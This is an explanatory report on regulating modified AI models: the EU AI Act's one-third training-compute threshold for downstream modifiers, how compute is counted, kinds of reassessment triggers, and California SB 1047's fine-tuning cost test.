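# When a Modified AI Model Needs a New Safety Assessment

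## What a modified model is and which duties can return

An AI model consists of an architecture and a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training. The architecture is the design by which a computer uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. Companies that build the most capable models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some laws now require this. Most models change after release. The company that trained the model (the original provider) updates it, other companies adapt it to their own products, and customers connect it to new software. A modification, in the broad sense, is any change to a model after its main training run, or to the tools, computing budget or safeguards it runs with. Rules on modified models determine which of these changes require a new or updated safety assessment.

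In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company releases a language model in January after testing whether it can carry out a cyberattack and finding that it gets stuck early. In June the company gives the model more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, in this case programming problems, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. The company also connects the model to a web browser and a command line. The product may keep its name, and most customers will notice only that it has got better at code. Someone now has to decide whether the January test results still apply to the June model.

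In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They mention the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank. A developer could similarly, in principle, replace every part of a model without changing its behaviour. They consider where to draw the line a matter for policy and law.

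### What a change can touch

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction matters because the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems. It also mattered in a Chinese court case over an app called AlienChat. The court held the app's developers, rather than the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because it found that components they had added around the model had elicited it. In the June update above, the reinforcement learning changes the model, while the browser and command line change the system.

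Most changes to a model's weights come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, typically on far less data than the main run used. Reinforcement learning after the main run is one form of fine-tuning. A developer can also merge two or more models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them, which produces a new model without a new training run.

Other techniques change a model's size or precision. In distillation, a developer trains a model, often a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a parent model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

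A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, or the inference compute, which is the computation the model uses while answering. A developer can increase inference compute by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it produce many candidate solutions and submitting the best. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list tool use, prompting and choosing the best of several solutions ("solution choice") as ways to make an existing model more capable.

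Safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a capable model, can be part of the model itself or of the system around it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, while input and output filters and access limits belong to the system.

| What changes | Technique | Does it use training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes, often a small share of the original run |
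| Weights | Merging | None for the merge itself |
| Size | Distillation | Yes, to train the new model |
| Precision | Quantisation | Little or none |
| Surroundings | New harness or tools, more inference compute | None, unless the developer also trains the model to use them |
| Safeguards | Removing filters, widening access | None |
| Safeguards | Fine-tuning away refusals | Yes, usually very little |

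### Training compute

The last column matters because several legal rules use training compute as their measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

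where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. The factor of six has a simple origin. Running a token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each weight should change costs about four more.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain worked examples of training compute. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model in the same list has only 600 million parameters but takes more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens, so size alone is a poor guide. Fine-tuning the first model on one billion tokens would take about 2.3 ×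 10^19 FLOP, or 0.03% of the original run. Since both runs use the same number of parameters, this share equals the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of original training tokens.

The formula suits reinforcement learning less well, because the model may generate many attempts for each update to its weights. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. With either method, someone has to decide which compute to count. The European Commission wants providers of models that may pose systemic risk (the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models) to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, and by the same logic it should include the attempts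 made during reinforcement learning. When a developer merges models, the compute behind the merged weights also counts. In distillation, the compute that trained the parent model does not count, so a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability and still have a low compute figure.

### Who makes the change

The company behind the January model has complete access to its weights, training records and earlier test results. A downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes a model first trained by someone else and does not act on that company's behalf, may have only some of this. If the original provider has published the weights, the modifier can download them and change them however it wants, including by removing refusals, often without the provider knowing. A third group of customers fine-tunes the model through an API, a remote connection. They send in training data, and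 the original provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the weights on its servers.

These situations differ in who controls the weights. That control determines who can inspect, restrict or withdraw the changed model and, to some extent, who can understand it. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that holds the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through an API. The original provider cannot foresee every change that others will make. In Europe, control also bears on legal responsibility. The European Commission says that whether the original provider or the customer counts as having modified the model depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. It gives fine-tuning through an API as the example. Such fine-tuning could therefore be treated as the original provider's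 own modification, though the Commission does not say so.

### Capability thresholds and safety arguments

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards or assessment. A company might set one at the point where its model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The EU AI Act's threshold is less specific. It puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if the model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission reads this as a level that rises as the best models improve. Because ability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. This figure is only a proxy for a capability threshold. How far a model sits below a capability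 threshold matters for modifications, because an improvement that would take a stronger model over it can leave a weaker one below.

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable in a stated use. It makes a main claim, such as that releasing the model will not make serious cyberattacks noticeably easier, and supports it with reasons, which are in turn supported by evidence. In January, the company in the invented case argued from inability, citing test results as evidence that the model fails at the steps such an attack requires. A model that could do those steps would need an argument from safeguards, namely that filters and refusals stop people from using it that way. Both kinds of argument rely on evidence about a particular version of the model in a particular setting. The company's argument is therefore in doubt if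 the model gets more reinforcement learning, because the January test results may no longer apply, or if it gets a command line, because the argument assumed a different set of tools.

To write an argument that covers future changes, a company would need to know an upper limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides such a limit and doubt that one will be developed soon.

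### The duties that can return

When a change triggers a new assessment, the work can range from a short filing to months of testing. EU law has the most complete list of possible duties to start from.

Notification is the lightest duty. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 presumption, or of learning that it will. In the same filing, the provider may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the systemic-risk class, though they count later as part of managing the risk.

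According to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines, providers must keep up-to-date technical records of a model's design, training and testing for authorities and for companies that build on the model. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks, evaluate the model (including adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risk assessment is the most demanding of these duties and the one most directly at issue in the June update.

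A public report lets outsiders see what a developer has done. The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content. This summary contains no test results, so readers can't use it to tell whether June's model is more dangerous than January's. Publishing an account of the risk assessment itself is a separate and more demanding task.

Finally, outside evaluation uses testers who do not work for the developer. It is the strongest check on a company that would rather find no change, but these testers are in short supply. In 2025, the European Commission described the field of external evaluators as still developing and expected their methods to be inconsistent at first.

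### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is a condition that makes a new or updated assessment due. The simplest triggers are based on the size of the change, usually measured in training compute. The best-known example is the EU's rule for downstream modifiers, which sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts, without safety tests. But the new browser and command line in the June update add no training compute.

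Under size rules, the same training can also lead to different duties depending on who does it. Suppose the January model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the June reinforcement learning adds 1.2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.02 × 10^25, which passes the threshold for the EU's presumption, so the original provider must notify. If a downstream modifier had done the same training, it would have used about 13% of the original compute, well below a third, and would ordinarily take on none of a provider's duties.

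A trigger based on measured capability depends on what the changed model can do. Some developers' policies call for a full assessment when a new model is "notably more capable" than an earlier one. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to measure the difference, which are to compare the two versions' profiles across a range of abilities or to compare their answers question by question. Either method can detect the effect of new tools if the testers supply them. Both require extensive testing, which is somewhat circular because the developer has to test the model to learn whether it needs a full assessment. They regard compute and similar measures as less demanding substitutes that are useful to the extent that they predict what direct testing would find.

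A materiality test requires a judgement about whether the change affected something the earlier assessment relied on. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The purpose can change without any technical work. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that somebody moves from a low-risk use into a high-risk area. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the definition does not fit them neatly. The weakness of any materiality test is that the company that made the change usually makes the first judgement, and in the June case two honest engineers could disagree about whether the change was material.

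The fourth kind is elapsed time. A company reassesses its model every set number of months, whether or not the model has changed. This catches small updates that add up and improvements in other people's harnesses, but a large change made the day after a review goes unassessed until the next one. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission combines this approach with others, expecting ongoing measures as well as more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

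Setting any of these triggers involves a trade-off. A loose trigger misses dangerous changes, and some evidence suggests that even cheap changes can matter. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of techniques applied after the main training run, most of which improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The models in that study are now old, and benchmark scores are not the same as dangerous ability, but a trigger based only on cost would have missed nearly all of these techniques.

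If even small changes trigger a reassessment, every update needs a new approval. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of downstream developers, and in early 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Nobody could assess all of those in depth, and trying to would burden small companies most. It could also make models less safe, because a developer that must repeat its whole assessment before changing anything has a reason to delay fixing a faulty safeguard.

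## The EU one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Recital 97, in the Act's non-binding introduction, says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". But no article specifies when a modified model counts as new, or when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider too.

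The European Commission filled this gap in section 3.2 (paragraphs 60 to 71) of its July 2025 guidelines. On its reading, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only by making a "significant change" to how general or capable the model is, or to the systemic risk it poses. The Commission uses training compute as an "indicative criterion" for this. It looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. (Some cross-references in the published text are out by three. They give paragraph 60 for this criterion, which is in paragraph 63.)

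The rule does not apply to original providers, whose own updates remain the same model in the Commission's eyes, however much compute they take.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission also says that every case needs its own assessment. But it says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so most companies will probably treat the one-third threshold as the rule until someone challenges it in court.

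### A broad test and a narrow indicator

The "significant change" test is much broader than the compute criterion. Suppose a company fine-tunes a strong model with published weights to remove its refusals, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below one-third. The model's abilities stay roughly the same, but the risk it poses could rise a lot, which looks like a significant change in systemic risk.

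It isn't clear whether this company becomes a provider. It might, because the Commission calls its criterion only indicative. The Commission also draws on the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. That test doesn't depend on what the changes cost.

The case for saying no rests on how the Commission has written and described the rule. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it uses 10^23 FLOP to indicate whether a model is general-purpose, and expressly allows for exceptions in both directions. Section 3.2 has no matching sentence for modifiers. In its published answers, the Commission also says that modifiers become providers only exceptionally, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the rule the same way after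 hearing from a Commission spokesperson. A company that strips out refusals with a small amount of compute therefore has little reason to expect the Commission to treat it as a provider, although a court could disagree.

Critics have focused on this mismatch. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that a compute threshold may work for some changes, such as fine-tuning, but may be insufficient for others that substantially alter behaviour and risk with little compute. Even for fine-tuning, that assessment of the threshold may be too generous, since removing a model's refusals is itself a kind of fine-tuning.

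### Why the line is relative

The Commission probably started with a fixed compute threshold for modifiers rather than a relative one. In April 2025, the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on its planned guidelines, and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reported that the draft set the threshold at around 3 × 10^21 FLOP. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, describes the draft threshold as already a third of the original model's compute. I find the first account more likely because a single figure in FLOP makes sense only for a fixed threshold.

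A fixed compute line is easier to cross when the model being modified is large. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with one billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and fine-tuning one with 100 billion parameters on the same data takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The first would have been under the April line by a factor of 50, and the second would have been over it by a factor of two.

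The Commission argued for a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters. It also wanted to avoid discouraging work on small models, which have a lower threshold but take proportionally less compute to modify.

A company that further trains all the weights of a dense model reaches the one-third line after training on one new token for every three in the original run. That is 1.1 trillion new tokens for a model trained on 3.3 trillion, or 12 trillion for a model trained on 36 trillion. A company adapting a model to its own customer service or legal work is unlikely to have anything close to that much text.

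The measure adjusts for a model's size but not for how much data the original provider trained it on. The guidelines' list of example models includes one with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens, and another with 1.7 billion, trained on 36 trillion. A modifier could train the second on twice as much new data before crossing the one-third threshold, although the two models are almost the same size. It isn't obvious why the same new data should matter half as much for the second model.

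The Commission expects a model modified with this much compute to change significantly, but it cites no experiment to support the one-third figure. It gives three reasons why such a change should bring duties. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know about its new properties. A modification this large has probably used a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission believes its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk.

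If the original provider cannot foresee changes above a third, as that last reason assumes, its own risk assessment presumably has to anticipate the smaller ones. But Williams and colleagues consider it unlikely that original developers can predict or mitigate the risks of every possible downstream modification.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects that more modifiers may become providers as modifications use more compute. It also says its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.

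### Which compute counts

The compute a company counts depends on the class of the model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it counts cumulative compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for generating all 100.

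This difference can decide whether a company becomes a provider. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. If a modifier generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, as in the Commission's example, it spends 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training. Now suppose that the training steps alone come to 10% of the base model's compute. On an ordinary base, the company can report 10%. On a systemic-risk base, it has to report about 43%, which makes it a provider. (This assumes that the samples are equally long and that a model of the same size generates them.)

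For reinforcement learning, the guidelines leave open whether the compute used to generate the model's attempts contributes "directly" to the parameter updates. This hardly matters if the base model is one with systemic risk, because the broader compute count for those models would include the attempts anyway. For other base models, it could determine whether a company exceeds the one-third threshold.

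Counting the compute behind all the combined weights is a sensible way to measure a merged model, but it's hard to apply to the person who merges the models. Someone who averages two models from different companies, each trained with the same amount of compute, does almost no computing. If the second model's training counts as part of the modification, that person has added 100% of the original compute and becomes a provider. If it doesn't count, the merge adds almost nothing. Two models that descend from the same ancestor also share much of their training, and the guidelines don't explain how to avoid counting that shared training twice.

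The Commission lets developers leave out the following:

- the training of the parent model (or "teacher") in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- evaluations and adversarial testing
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learned from it, including failed experiments
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
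- repeated calculations that a developer makes only to save memory.

Most of these exclusions are easy to defend. For instance, if evaluations counted, a company near the threshold would have a reason to test less. The Commission's exclusion of most of the compute used for distillation is harder to justify, because a distilled model can inherit so much ability. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank distillation as the most extensive way to customise a model, above fine-tuning.

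Companies may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The Commission expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A 30% margin is reasonable for a single estimate, but the one-third test divides one estimate by another. If a company reports that its modification took 30% of the original compute, and each figure could be off by up to the full margin, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 56%. The extremes require errors in opposite directions, which are less likely if the company uses the same method for both figures.

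### When the original compute is unknown

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original provider used and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third threshold with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

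Suppose two companies modify a base model that was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and only the first knows that figure. The first company's threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while the second must use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24, which is 50 times lower. Both make the same change, which creates the same risk and uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4% of the original compute. The first company takes on none of a provider's duties. The second has used about six times its threshold, so it takes on the full set of duties for a systemic-risk model.

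The gap can be even wider for ordinary models. If the original model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 80 times the fallback threshold.

The fallback threshold is strict because the Commission derived it from the smallest models in each class. For a base model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, the fallback equals the actual threshold, and for any larger model the actual threshold is higher. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk even though it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If such a model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its actual threshold would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier who didn't know the model's training compute would get a more lenient threshold than one who did.

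How often the fallback applies will depend largely on what original providers disclose. If a provider has published a model's weights, anyone can work out the number of parameters, and a modifier who also knows the number of training tokens can roughly estimate the training compute. For a closed model, both numbers may be secret. The provider could spare its customers the much lower fallback threshold by publishing the training compute, but it has no strong reason to do so because the customers bear the consequences.

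### What a modifier owes as a provider

A company that crosses the one-third threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model takes on fairly light duties, because Recital 109 limits them to the modification. Suppose a company trains a 3.3-trillion-token model on another 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 36% of the original amount. It must document its changes, publish a summary of the new training content, and have a copyright policy that covers the new data. It can leave the first 3.3 trillion tokens to the original provider. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the company releases the model under a licence that qualifies as free and open-source and doesn't monetise it, it may be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

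None of this requires the company to test for dangerous abilities. Its technical records must cover testing and evaluation results, but the company only has to write these down and make them available to the authorities on request. For companies that modify ordinary models, the one-third rule is therefore mostly about transparency.

If the base model is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks through EU SEND, the document platform specified on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. The modifier also takes on all the other systemic-risk duties, including evaluating the model and protecting it against theft.

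A company that modifies a model can contest the classification. For example, it might use a great deal of compute to turn a leading model into a narrow translation tool, then argue that the result no longer matches the most advanced models. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

It's less clear how far a modifier's duties on systemic risk are limited to the modification. The Commission sets that limit for the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary, but doesn't repeat it in the part on systemic risk. In practice, a company could hardly evaluate a modification separately, because testers have to run the whole model. A modifier could compare the model before and after its change, but it may lack the original provider's test results and training records.

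Original providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes such a model. A modifier could therefore owe a risk assessment while the original provider is still in its transition period. Lawyers differ on what to call the modified model. Clifford Chance thinks the Commission has avoided expressly calling it a new model, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a modifier that passes one third as creating a "new" model (the quotation marks are Orrick's).

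### Modifications that add up

The one-third rule applies to each modifier separately, so a model can change a great deal without any company exceeding the threshold. Suppose a systemic-risk model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One company adds 6 × 10^24, or 30%, and releases the result. A second company takes that version and adds another 6 × 10^24, which is 30% of the original compute or 23% of the compute behind the version it received. Neither company becomes a provider on either calculation, but the final model was trained with 60% more compute than the one the original provider assessed.

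If each company in a chain adds just under a third of the compute behind the model it receives, three companies can more than double the total. A single company might also try to split a large modification into two smaller ones. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications, although the Commission would have good grounds to treat an obviously artificial split as a single modification. Long chains of modifications this large are probably rare at present, because few single modifications reach a third, but they would become more likely under the conditions the Commission says it is preparing for.

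A related gap appears around 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Suppose a base model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, or about 31%. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, so the modified model's provider must notify the Commission, but it is hard to say who that provider is.

The original provider is probably not responsible for the modified version. It has to monitor its model's compute throughout the model's lifecycle, but the Commission defines the lifecycle as development by the provider or on its behalf, and says that different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model. The original model's compute is still 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its provider may not know that the modified version exists.

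The modifier's compute is below the one-third threshold, so the indicative criterion doesn't make it a provider either. On a straightforward reading of the guidelines, nobody has to notify. A lawyer could argue that pushing a model over 10^25 is in itself a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider under the broader test. The counting rules would then support treating the result as a systemic-risk model, since a developer that builds on existing weights must include the compute used to train them in the cumulative total. But a company that accepted this argument would be volunteering for heavy duties that the Commission's published answers suggest it doesn't have.

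The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That would settle the model's classification, but someone would still have to be the provider and carry out the duties.

A small difference in compute can determine whether a modifier becomes a provider. If the modifier had added 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^24, it would have passed one third and become the provider of a model trained with 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, with all the duties that follow. The two amounts differ by only 8%, far less than the 30% margin of error.

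### The case for sparing small modifiers, and the alternatives

The European Commission defends the high threshold mainly by arguing that many European businesses adapt existing models and don't build their own. Its spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all of a provider's obligations. The Commission says the threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The original provider must also give these developers information about its model's abilities and limits.

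This argument is strong for ordinary models. A lower threshold would produce a great many documents about minor changes, and few would give the authorities any information about severe risks. The argument is weaker for systemic-risk models, where a change that takes little compute can remove a safeguard that the original provider's assessment relied on. But even for these models, a lower threshold would mainly affect companies that intend to obey the law, since someone who removes a model's refusals in order to misuse it is unlikely to file a notification. It would still give the Commission clearer grounds to act against a company that openly distributes such a model on the EU market.

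In March 2025, before the final guidelines, Williams and colleagues compared three approaches. The first is to regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. This would apply only to developers who meet certain criteria, ideally those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. The one-third rule is a version of this approach, but it selects developers by how much compute they use, which is at best loosely related to how much risk they add.

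Another approach is to make original developers responsible for reducing the risks of later modifications, by building in safeguards or limiting what customers can change. This concentrates the duties on a few well-resourced companies. Williams and colleagues warn that it won't address every risk, may leave a regulator unable to step in when the original developer's measures fail, and could make developers too restrictive. It also depends on the developer controlling access to the weights. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can screen its customers' training data or refuse a job, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights.

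The last approach adds no new regulation of modifiers and relies on voluntary guidance or on clarifying how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, applies to them. Williams and colleagues expect that this won't be enough by itself. They recommend that governments issue guidance now, include some duties to reduce modification risks in any regulation of original developers, and monitor the downstream market. Governments should also be prepared to add targeted duties where downstream developers can still raise risk to unacceptable levels. The EU has regulated modifiers directly earlier than this plan would, but with a threshold so high that few companies fall under the rule.

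Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold and add a second test. A modifier would also carry out "consequence scanning", a structured attempt to identify a change's possible consequences, and ask whether the change introduces or amplifies a risk. They combine this with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a company lists the ways something could go wrong and ranks them by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. Duties would increase with the extent of the modification and the severity and likelihood of harm.

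Their examples show risks that a compute threshold leaves out. In one, a company fine-tunes a model on data that happens to include several news reports of misconduct at the same organisation, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. In another, developers use human feedback to train a model but omit psychological warning signs, and the model gives harmful advice to someone at risk of suicide. In a third, a system answers maintenance questions from company documents that are out of date, so its answers endanger workers, although nobody has changed the model's weights.

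These harms are serious, but they mostly affect particular people in particular settings. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models are meant for dangers on a much larger scale, and other laws already cover some of the harms in these examples. A test that made a company a model provider every time it found an added risk could therefore cover many businesses whose problems have little to do with the model rules. The test would also depend heavily on the honesty and skill of the company doing the scanning. The advantage is that a company could no longer ignore a dangerous change just because it used little compute.

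Hacker and Holweg also propose that the original provider test the base model under standard conditions and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can give both versions the same input and see whether a fault comes from the original or from the modification. This works well for the false accusation, but less well for a dangerous ability that the base model already had and that its refusal training kept hidden. The base model would look safe in the test, and the modifier would get all the blame.

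To address gaps in the current rule, Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would help authorities track the cumulative effect of successive changes. Smaller companies would get simpler ways to comply but would remain liable for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for defective products. They want the directive and the AI Act to use the same definition of a substantial modification. The Commission's guidelines don't link the two, since they apply only to the AI Act and expressly leave out liability, so a company that stays under the one-third threshold may still have to pay for damage its modified model causes.

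### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can also evaluate a model before its release. A modifier that has become the provider of a systemic-risk model can be fined just for failing to notify the Commission.

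Some of the procedure was still in draft more than two months later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes proposed rules for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office would normally have five years to pursue a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would be able to see the case file only through outside advisers.

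The long period could matter for modifiers, because the Commission may have trouble finding those that have passed the one-third threshold. Each company calculates its own compute as a share of the original model's, often using its own estimate of the original figure. If it arrives at 28%, it files nothing and isn't expected to document its estimate, because that expectation applies only to providers. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, but they would need some reason to suspect that the modifier had become a provider.

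## US state laws: the SB 1047 cost test and the "substantially modified" standard

In August 2024, almost a year before the European Commission published its one-third rule, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which measured fine-tuning by a fixed amount of compute and by the cost of that compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so its test never took effect. California enacted a narrower law in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since drawn heavily on it. For modified models, the 2025 law uses the phrase "substantially modified" instead of numbers and largely leaves developers to work out what it means.

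### When fine-tuning made a new covered model

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if a developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became a "developer" with the full set of duties, starting with a written safety protocol before training began. Unlike the EU's rule for modifiers, this test also applied to a company that fine-tuned its own model.

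The company had to price the compute at the average market rate for cloud computing at the start of fine-tuning, so it couldn't stay below $10 million by using chips it already owned.

Both conditions had to hold, so only the one that was harder to meet mattered. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour, so 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost about $42 million at $2 an hour. A company would have spent $10 million after only 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the compute threshold. The cost condition would have excluded nobody who met the compute threshold unless the price fell below about 47 cents an hour.

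Lower estimates from the time lead to the same result. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. At that rate, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $21 million, about twice the limit.

For newly trained models, by contrast, a developer could have used 10^26 operations and stayed well below $100 million on Clark's figure, so thezvi considered that the 10^26 requirement no longer mattered in practice. The $100 million condition equals $1 for every 10^18 operations, while the $10 million condition for fine-tuning equals only 33 cents. Falling prices would therefore have loosened the test for new models long before they loosened the test for fine-tuning.

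From 2027, a state agency could have revised both compute figures but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. If compute had become very cheap, larger and larger fine-tuning runs would have fallen below the cost threshold, and only the legislature could have prevented this.

### Derivatives and the duties that stayed behind

A modified model that didn't count as a new covered model could still be a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The bill listed four kinds:

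- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning, such as access to new tools
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software.

The cost figure in the third item looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, it excludes a $5 million fine-tuning run, which costs too little to produce either a new covered model or a derivative. At $2 an hour, it excludes every run below about 7 × 10^24 operations, including nearly every run anyone would use to remove a model's refusals.

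The drafters probably didn't intend this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Courts would also have had to interpret the bill "liberally" to achieve its purposes, so a judge might well have included the cheaper runs.

Some of the original developer's duties covered only the derivatives it controlled, not copies on strangers' computers. It had to protect the derivatives it controlled against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours.

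Other duties had no such limit. The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning harm on the scale of a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It had to explain in its protocol how the tests dealt with post-training modifications, which expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm from derivatives. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause such harm.

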